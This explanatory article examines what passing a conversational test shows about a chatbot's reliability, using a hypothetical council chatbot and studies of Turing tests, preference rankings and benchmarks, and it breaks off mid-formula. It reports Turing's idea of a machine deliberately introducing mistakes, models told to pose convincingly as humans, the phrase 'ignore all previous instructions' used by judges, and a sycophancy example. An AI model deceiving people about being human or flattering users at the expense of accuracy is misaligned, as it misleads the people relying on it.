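# What a Passed Conversational Test Shows About a Chatbot's Everyday Reliability

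## Conversational tests, reliability and fitness for use

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. People tend to judge chatbots by conversing with them. A conversational test is any test that rates a chatbot by how a conversation with it goes. The chatbot passes when a judge takes it for a human, when users prefer its answers to a rival's, or when somebody tries it out and sees nothing wrong.

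People who rely on a chatbot need to know its everyday reliability, meaning how consistently it gives correct and usable answers to their actual questions under ordinary conditions of use. Good performance before launch does not guarantee this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice among the systems that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in deployment.

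A hypothetical city council is considering a chatbot to answer residents' enquiries about matters such as bin collections, parking permits and local taxes. Staff asked it 20 trial questions and saw no mistakes in the answers. The council must now decide what it can infer from those answers about how the chatbot will handle enquiries that residents send in their own words, with no staff reading along, and whether that is enough to open it to the public.

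### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. The model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, based on the question, any background instructions, any documents the system has looked up and the answer so far. The system turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a resident asks which day the garden-waste lorry comes, the probabilities might be 80% for "Tuesday" and 15% for "Wednesday" (made-up figures). Most people who ask will then read Tuesday, about one in seven will read Wednesday, and the rest of the answer will follow from the word drawn.

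Developers can turn off the random draw so that the system always takes the likeliest token, but answers may still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from an AI company, attributes this mainly to changing server load. Servers process many users' requests together, and changes in the batch size alter the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This can slightly change the result, which is enough to change the system's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Hydari and Iqbal add causes outside the calculation, such as a changed web page, a different retrieved document or a new version of the model. So the council's staff saw one possible answer to each of their 20 questions and don't know what the others look like.

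### Three kinds of conversational test

The imitation test, better known as the Turing test, is the oldest. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, then try to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator is often wrong. Researchers disagree about how often, because Turing set neither a length for the game nor a number of rounds, according to the entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). Some take their pass mark from Turing's forecast that interrogators would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Others ask whether interrogators pick the machine as the human more often than chance would predict. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed by this second standard in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing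 Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), where interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time.

None of these pass marks depends on correct answers as such. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and after about 30 seconds receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing also expected a machine built for the game to "deliberately introduce mistakes" in its arithmetic, because perfect sums would reveal that it was a machine.

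In a preference vote, a user sends one request to two chatbots and chooses between their answers, and an organiser pools many such choices into a ranking. The best-known version began as an academic project, described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and now belongs to a company, LMArena, whose stated aim is to show which models "people genuinely prefer". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), users see two anonymous answers side by side and can prefer either one, call it a tie, or reject both as bad. They learn which models wrote the answers only after voting. A pass here means winning votes or ranking high.

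Chen and colleagues also offer a simple model of how a voter decides. The two answers have perceived qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, and the voter has a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If neither answer reaches it, so that $\max(q_a, q_b) < r$, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter picks the one that seems better. The model includes only perceived quality, so a confident error that the voter fails to notice doesn't count against the chatbot.

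The ranking also shows buyers which model people preferred, but not how often they found neither answer acceptable. Chen and colleagues looked at about 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, comparing pairs of models that did not change during that time. Voters called both answers bad in 17.1% of cases on average. In fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, yet the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed the same throughout the 2024 votes. Users had become harder to satisfy, but the order of the models hardly reflected this.

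The council ran a trial chat, a practice that people who follow AI call "vibe-testing". In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people do it. They surveyed 51 volunteers found through social media, nearly all of them technical, and 82% said they had tested a model this way. Respondents usually tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' outputs side by side. In the output, 92% said they looked for correctness, 59% for clarity and 41% for fit with the way they work.

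That makes the trial chat the conversational test closest to the council's concerns, because testers at least mean to check whether the answers are right. But they can only catch mistakes they recognise. There is also no fixed pass mark, because the tester picks both the questions and the standard. Itzhak and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewriting coding problems to suit different imaginary users, from beginner to advanced, and having AI judges compare the answers from each user's point of view. In several comparisons, the preferred model changed with the user. The survey provides little evidence about how non-technical people test chatbots (they made up 6% of the sample), and the experiment covered only coding. Still, a council whose staff wrote all 20 questions themselves should worry that the results depend on who is asking.

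### Question sets with answer keys

A tester can also fix the questions and the correct answers in advance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts public benchmarks, whose results others can reproduce and check, with the anecdotal method of asking a model a few questions and forming an impression. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a reply is marked correct only if its final answer matches the key.

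Scoring against an answer key removes the tester's impression from the score but doesn't ensure that the questions were the right ones. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, which suits short answers better than advice. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

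Conversational tests, like benchmarks, can lack construct validity or context validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If voters favour long, well-laid-out answers, a preference vote has poor construct validity as a test of accuracy, however many people take part. Context validity is how well a result from one setting holds in another; the nearest terms in Bean and colleagues' review are ecological and predictive validity. For example, a member of the council's staff might type "What does a resident's parking permit cost?", while a resident might type "got a ticket outside my own house do i need the permit thing". A correct answer to the first question is weak evidence that the chatbot will answer the second correctly.

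### Can it, does it every time, and is it good enough?

After a trial chat with no errors, people tend to conclude that the chatbot "works". That conclusion combines three separate questions: whether the chatbot can do the task at all, whether it does it every time, and whether it is good enough for the particular use.

Researchers use two measures to distinguish ability from repeatability. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k attempts. If three residents ask how to replace a lost parking permit and only two get the right procedure, the task counts as solved under pass@3 but failed under pass^3. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on analytical work, traces pass@k to research on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Each measure suits the setting it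 came from, because a programmer can run five attempts and keep the one that works, whereas a resident usually asks once and acts on the answer.

The two measures can differ widely. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a system that succeeds 70% of the time. It will get at least one of three attempts right in about 97% of cases, but all three in only 34.3%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a similar gap for current models, which attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once and 17.60% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest every-time score, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success in a single attempt but second on every-time success, so the ranking also depends on the measure. These were multi-step jobs in business software, much harder than looking up a bin collection day, so the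 council shouldn't expect similar figures. But one correct answer per question still wouldn't show whether its chatbot is reliable or happened to get those answers right.

Consistency alone does not make a chatbot reliable either. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is a system's success rate on a task. The score is 0 when the system succeeds half the time, and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. A chatbot that gives every resident the same wrong collection day is therefore perfectly consistent. Everyday reliability requires answers that are correct and stay the same, both when a question is repeated and when it is reworded. Rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning still disrupted many of the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

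Whether a success rate is good enough depends partly on the kind of failures that occur, and good wording gives little warning of them. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) separate formal linguistic competence, getting the form of the language right, from functional competence, using language to get things done in the world. A sentence can be faultless in form and still send a resident to the wrong office. The terms below describe what to look for besides the wording.

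| Term | Meaning | Example from the invented council |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A statement that is false, outdated or unsupported. People often call an invented one a hallucination. | The chatbot quotes last year's charge for a garden-waste bin, or describes a discount that does not exist. |
| Abstention | Declining to answer, or replying "I don't know", instead of guessing. | A resident asks whether an unusual extension needs permission, and the chatbot refers the question to the planning office. |
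| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and accuracy. | Of the answers the chatbot gives at 80% confidence, 80% turn out to be right. If only 60% do, it is overconfident. |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. | A resident writes, "I can ignore this fine while I appeal, can't I?" and the chatbot agrees, although the rules differ. |

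Fitness for use is a judgement that a system is good enough for a specified purpose and set of users, given the consequences of its errors. The same chatbot can be fit for one job and unfit for another. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work before it takes effect, but still be unacceptable when it runs unattended. They class customer-service chatbots as unattended systems.

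The council could let its staff use the chatbot to draft replies and correct the bad ones before sending them. On the public website, nobody would correct the replies before residents read them. Some errors would also do more harm than others. A wrong closing time for the library wastes somebody's afternoon, while a wrong deadline for appealing a fine may cause a resident to miss the chance to appeal. The chatbot could have given the same answers to the 20 trial questions in either case, so the council has to decide which errors it can tolerate in each use before it can say whether 20 good answers are enough.

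## Working out what the passed test measured

The council has to work out what the trial chat measured before it can weigh the 20 good answers. A chatbot can legitimately pass a test because of a quality other than reliability. The imitation test is a well-documented example, because its researchers recorded the judges' questions and the reasons for their decisions.

### How Jones and Bergen ran the imitation test

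At the University of California San Diego, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began with a simpler version of the test, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games when it had the instructions that worked best, compared with 66% for real people. The rate was 20% for the older GPT-3.5 and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a controlled repeat, in which the rates were 54% for GPT-4, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people.

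In this two-party version, a judge who calls everybody human gives every chatbot a perfect score. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, therefore used Turing's original arrangement, in which the judge must choose between a person and a machine. They released a preprint in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published the study, with an extra experiment, in May 2026.

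The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge saw two chats side by side and had up to five minutes to question both partners, in messages of at most 300 characters. The judges then picked the human, said how confident they were and explained their choice. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

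The four chatbots were ELIZA and three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. Jones and Bergen used two prompts, or sets of written instructions, for the language models. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it the rules of the game, recent news and details that participants would know, such as the students' class schedule. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This persona had done best in a pilot study of five prompts and seven models. GPT-4o received only the plain prompt.

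The table shows how often judges picked the chatbot as the human. At 50%, they did no better than guessing.

| Chatbot and prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
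| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |

A score near 50% is ambiguous, because a chatbot would also get it if the judges weren't trying. The study included ELIZA to check for this. The judges identified it as the machine about three times in four, so they were paying at least some attention. When GPT-4.5 used its persona, judges in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance.

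Jones and Bergen also ran 15-minute games to address the complaint that five minutes is too short. They recruited 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Judges took it for the human 59% of the time, which was only just distinguishable from chance, but the extra time clearly hadn't enabled them to spot it.

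The plain-prompt results also depended on who was judging. GPT-4.5 and Llama both scored significantly below 50% with student judges but not with Prolific participants, although the prompts were nearly the same. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. So even a report that a chatbot failed the imitation test is incomplete without a description of the judges.

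### What the judges rewarded

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, for instance about the other party's day or job, and in half of all games they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, or the way the conversation flowed (23%), and some just had a feeling. A judge could do all this without checking whether a single statement was true, so GPT-4.5's 73% doesn't measure how often it gets facts wrong.

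Knowledge could even count against a chatbot. Some judges decided that a partner was human because it didn't know something any AI should know, and this was among the reasons that most often led to a correct verdict. Others picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Ignorance and rudeness can make a chatbot seem human, but they don't help a resident who is asking about a parking permit.

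The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% by giving it a character to play. The added instructions contained nothing that would help it answer factual questions. If the council's supplier gave its chatbot a friendly local manner, staff might find the conversation much more convincing even if the chatbot still made the same mistakes about permit fees.

A low score can also mislead. GPT-4o scored 21%, no better than ELIZA, although it could summarise a document or write a computer program and ELIZA could do neither. According to Jones and Bergen, GPT-4o reached 77% in an earlier two-party test when it had a persona to play. The two-party test is easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the 21% reflected GPT-4o's instructions more than its abilities. A buyer who used the imitation test to screen chatbots for usefulness would have rejected both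 GPT-4o and ELIZA.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" and that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by displaying knowledge. According to the journal article, judges compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines behave. This would explain how a machine could beat real people at seeming human. A chatbot playing a slangy, introverted 19-year-old may fit a judge's idea of a human better than the actual human in the other chat, who had no instructions to play anyone. This kind of comparison also means that scores may change as people's expectations of AI change, even if the chatbots stay the same.

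### What a pass still shows

Jones and Bergen nonetheless make a reasonable case that the test has value. Judges can ask anything they like and follow up on a weak answer. A fixed set of questions doesn't allow that, and a model may have memorised the answers if the questions were in its training data. The standard is also demanding, because a chatbot reaches 50% only if it seems more human than a real person in half of the games. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone can't achieve this.

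A pass is fair evidence that a chatbot can follow informal conversation and stick to its instructions, even though the persona prompt affected the result and slang is a superficial trick. The prompt only describes the character, so the model still has to make sense of unpredictable messages, reply in character and avoid contradicting itself, over some 22 messages in the longer games. ELIZA's fixed rules couldn't do this. Both abilities would help with residents who write in fragments and change the subject halfway through. A pass is also direct evidence that people may mistake the chatbot for a member of staff, which the council would want to know before deciding how to label it.

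None of these abilities guarantees that an answer about council tax is right, so the council needs a way to judge how much a pass should raise its confidence that the chatbot's answers are right.

### Weighing a pass as evidence

A pass is evidence of reliability only to the extent that reliable chatbots pass more often than unreliable ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{reliable})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unreliable})}$$

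The likelihood ratio is the share of reliable chatbots that would pass the test divided by the share of unreliable ones that would. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a chatbot is reliable after it passes are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, a pass provides no evidence about whether the chatbot is reliable.

Suppose that the council has decided what it means by "reliable" and initially thinks the chatbot has a 50% chance of meeting that standard. Suppose also that 95% of reliable chatbots would get through the 20 trial questions without a visible mistake, and that 80% of unreliable ones would too. (All these figures are invented.) Out of 100 reliable and 100 unreliable chatbots, 95 and 80 would pass. The chance that a chatbot is reliable, given that it passed, is then

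$$\frac{95}{95 + 80} \approx 54\%.$$

The flawless trial has raised the council's confidence by about four percentage points. If the council had been more sceptical and started at 20%, its confidence would have risen to about 23%.

It is plausible that 80% of unreliable chatbots would pass, because the staff asked clear questions about familiar services. A chatbot that gets 99% of such questions right will answer 20 in a row correctly about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$), even if it often goes wrong when residents ask in their own words. Mistakes that the staff miss raise the pass rate further.

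When a test is easy, a failure is much more informative than a pass. On the same figures, only 5 of the 100 reliable chatbots would fail, compared with 20 of the 100 unreliable ones, so a failure would have lowered the council's confidence from 50% to 20%.

The council could learn more from a pass by asking questions that unreliable chatbots tend to get wrong. Staff might use real enquiries from last year's inbox, including confused ones and ones based on a mistaken idea of the rules. Perhaps only 80% of reliable chatbots would pass this harder test, so the council would reject some good ones. But if just 20% of unreliable chatbots passed, a pass would raise the council's confidence that the chatbot is reliable from 50% to 80%.

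In the imitation test, judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a stock trick for breaking a chatbot out of its role, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because the text that models learn from is full of such things. Jones and Bergen caution that the odd messages may simply have come from more skilful judges. Still, the council's 20 polite questions about bins may resemble small talk and be similarly poor at exposing a chatbot's weaknesses.

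Jones and Bergen didn't measure reliability, so their results don't give the ratio for the imitation test. But the same model passed with one prompt and failed with another, which suggests that passing depends heavily on things unrelated to factual accuracy. The ratio could even be below 1, because judges sometimes treat ignorance as a sign that they are talking to a human. If 60% of reliable chatbots and 75% of unreliable ones passed, a pass should lower the council's confidence from 50% to about 44%.

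These pass rates are guesses and reliability is a matter of degree, so nobody should put "54% reliable" in a committee paper. The calculation is still useful because it makes the council consider how a bad chatbot would have done on the same questions. If staff can't think of any question in the trial that a bad chatbot would probably have got wrong, they should treat the ratio as close to 1.

### Formal benchmarks often have the same problem

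Relying on published benchmark scores may not spare the council this work, because benchmarks can lack construct validity too. Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every article they reviewed.

The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model, first checked against human decisions on 50 articles, screened those and left 522 for 29 experts to sort by hand. The experts kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its creators made.

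About a fifth of the articles (21.8%) didn't define the quality they set out to measure. Of the definitions in the rest, 47.8% were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. So only about four in ten benchmarks had a stated, widely agreed definition. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. In a summary of the review, Bean and colleagues add that many apparent wins could be due to chance, because 84% of the articles used neither uncertainty estimates nor statistical tests.

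These percentages are approximate. For most articles, one expert did the main assessment. Two experts assessed 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Neither limitation seems likely to overturn the main finding, given how large the gaps are.

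In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from datasets that happened to be readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Council staff who write their own trial questions may introduce a similar fault without noticing, because they know what the services are called and which details matter.

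The review ends with eight recommendations for people who design benchmarks. The right-hand column of the table adapts them to the council's trial.

| Recommendation | What the council could do |
|---|---|
| Define the quality to be measured | Write down what counts as a correct and usable answer, and which services the chatbot must cover. |
| Measure only that quality | Mark accuracy separately from tone, length and layout. |
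| Use a representative set of tasks | Draw questions at random from past enquiries, and ask some of them in several different wordings. |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | If the questions come from the website's help page, note that residents' own enquiries are messier. |
| Prepare for contamination, where a model has already met the test material | Keep some questions secret from the supplier. |
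| Use statistics to compare models | Give the number of questions and the margin of error alongside each score. |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether one service or one kind of wording causes most of the wrong answers. |
| Justify the test's validity | Explain why a good score should predict good answers to residents. |

Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They praise its clear description and its varied, purpose-written questions. They also note that models do markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the training data included the original ones. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that its users need to be clearer when they treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. Similarly, the council's trial supports a claim about questions like those the staff asked, and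 each broader claim needs its own evidence.

### Can construct validity be put into numbers?

Ryan Kearns, a co-author of the review, attempted this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026. The approach comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as openness directly and have to infer it from many imperfect questions. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on one mathematics test predicted their geography scores as well as they predicted scores on another mathematics test, there would be little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

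The usual statistical model for this is

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is a list of a chatbot's test scores, $f$ is a shorter list of underlying abilities, $L$ records how strongly each score depends on each ability, and $e$ is error peculiar to each test, such as a confusing instruction. Researchers observe only $x$ and estimate the rest from the way scores rise and fall together across many models.

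Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. In the usual statistical model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests had in common. This factor tracked the size of the models, and Kearns argues that it largely stood in for size, though it looked like general ability. The thesis therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", which explicitly lets abilities depend on size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. In this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

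It is less clear that including size made the difference. A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Most of the effect may have come from changing the assumed curve.

Kearns also checked whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a set of puzzles that the model hadn't seen. They predicted better than the main rival method on 12 of the 19 sets, with a lower average error (1.156 against 1.473). But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), so it could easily be due to chance. The puzzles were also artificial and entirely multiple-choice, and the scoring took whichever option a model rated most probable, so a model couldn't decline to answer. The thesis offers a promising way to study benchmarks, but it doesn't yet provide a validity score that a buyer could look up.

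The council has one chatbot and 20 answers, far too little for this kind of analysis, but it could borrow the idea if it tried several chatbots. One officer could mark their answers to two sets of questions for accuracy against the council's written rules, while a colleague marked the same answers for friendliness. If the chatbots rank in much the same order for accuracy on both sets, but in a different order for friendliness, the officer is probably marking accuracy. If the accuracy marks follow the friendliness marks, the council should check whether the officer is rewarding a pleasant manner.

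## How one good conversation becomes a general verdict

Staff who have read 20 good answers will form an opinion about thousands of questions they never asked. They do the same with people. If a new colleague explains the parking rules well, it is reasonable to assume they can also renew a permit. This habit works less well with chatbots. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

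### How people generalise from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalization function. They write it as $b(x \mid x', f)$, a person's belief, after seeing model $f$ answer question $x'$, that it will answer another question $x$ correctly.

In an online survey, participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey never named the model. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks covering school subjects, law, business and logic puzzles.

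When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates. A correct answer about a sitcom, for example, has no obvious bearing on arithmetic. So the researchers trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of those as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 examples.

After training on most of these examples, BERT, a small language model from 2018, could often predict whether people would revise their estimate from the two questions and the result of the first. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based only on whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A single visible mistake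 in the council's trial might therefore have affected the staff's opinion more than any one of the 20 good answers.

### Why a more capable model can do worse in use

People's guesses about a model also affect which questions they give it. Vafa and colleagues express a model's performance in use as

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of the model's work that consists of question $x$, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A more capable model gets more questions right, which raises $t$. But it may also lead people to hand over questions that it can't answer, which changes $h$.

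In their example, two models are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do advanced calculus but, oddly, not basic calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it is right every time. The same user sees the second model do advanced calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. If the user asks equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though the second model can do everything the first can and more.

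To find out whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them on how well people's beliefs would match their performance. The score rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong:

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $b$ is the person's belief that the model will be right, and $\alpha$ is the extra weight on wrong answers. Setting $\alpha = 1$ suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and $\alpha = 99$ suits one who wants to be 99% sure. GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at $\alpha = 1$, with 0.569, but worst at $\alpha = 99$, with 0.379. Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored best at $\alpha = 99$, with 0.392.

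That reversal is real but tiny, and it depends on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, for randomly drawn pairs of questions. Nobody in the study used a model for real work. The more useful finding may be that the scores are so close. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the model, on average, on the questions it gets wrong. By that estimate, people would have given each of the eight models roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The stronger models made fewer mistakes, but people would have been no better at predicting them.

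Llama-2, an older Meta model, correctly tracked footballers swapping positions in one puzzle, then failed an almost identical one. Survey participants who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second right. The council's staff would probably also become more confident about the next permit question after seeing one answered correctly.

### Judging a chatbot by what people find hard

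In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) attribute such mistakes to what they call human projection, the assumption that whatever is difficult for a human is also difficult for an AI. People therefore expect an AI that answers a hard question to manage anything easier, and they expect little of one that fails an easy question.

One study compared ChatGPT 3.5 with people on 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success did not correlate with how hard people found a problem. The study's participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though less strongly than they did for a human. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

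In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded on 66% of both easy and hard problems. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. At the end, participants had to choose a policy.

Among participants whose AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chat partner, 34% gave it both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best policy. Among those whose AI was described as a "black box" and had all the human touches removed, only 15% gave it both kinds and 73% chose the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a first name and a chatty manner may encourage the council's staff to assume that a chatbot is good at the same things as a person.

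Projection can also make people reject a good chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. From its real conversations, they showed about 900 current or expectant parents answers that were equally useless, though some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is no help, but it is a more understandable mistake than an answer about baby food. Afterwards, 49% of parents who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

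A more recent experiment gives only partial support. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. But bids averaged only slightly less after errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) than after errors on hard ones ($0.25), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

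This study tested the idea with a different task, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results. Easy errors did reduce people's stated expectations of AI more than hard errors did, but they didn't clearly change what people would pay. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with an unhumanlike pattern of errors if the pattern is clear. The pattern in their study was unusually clear, because the errors all fell at one end of the scale and participants saw a summary of the results. Staff who have seen 20 correct answers and no errors can't learn such a pattern.

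Impressions also carry over between different tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with a different accuracy for each. For every 10 points higher that people estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they adjusted their estimates in the right direction but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

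Some generalizing from one test is reasonable, since Kearns found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. That pattern helps people choose between models, but it is much less useful for predicting where a particular model will fail. If the council's chatbot writes very clear letters, staff may start out too trusting of its answers about planning law, and they could need many corrections before they change their minds.

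### How votes become a ranking

A preference vote seems to avoid the problem of one person's impression by pooling a huge number of them. LMArena, which now operates as Arena, does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each chatbot $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and the chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

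$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 3 to 1. The model multiplies them to get odds of 4.5 to 1 for A against C, or a win rate of about 82%, even if no user ever compared A with C. On a chess-style scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, A would be about 70 points above B, and B about 191 above C.

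The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 500 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so no score corresponds to "correct" or "good enough for the public". Three chatbots that all misstated the council's permit rules could still produce exactly these results if voters preferred A's explanation.

The gaps at the top of a ranking can also be too small to matter to a buyer. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead just over 51%.

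### What wins votes besides correctness

Longer answers tend to win. LMSYS, the research group that created the ranking, estimated the effect in 2024 by adding style to the calculation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which amounts to

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

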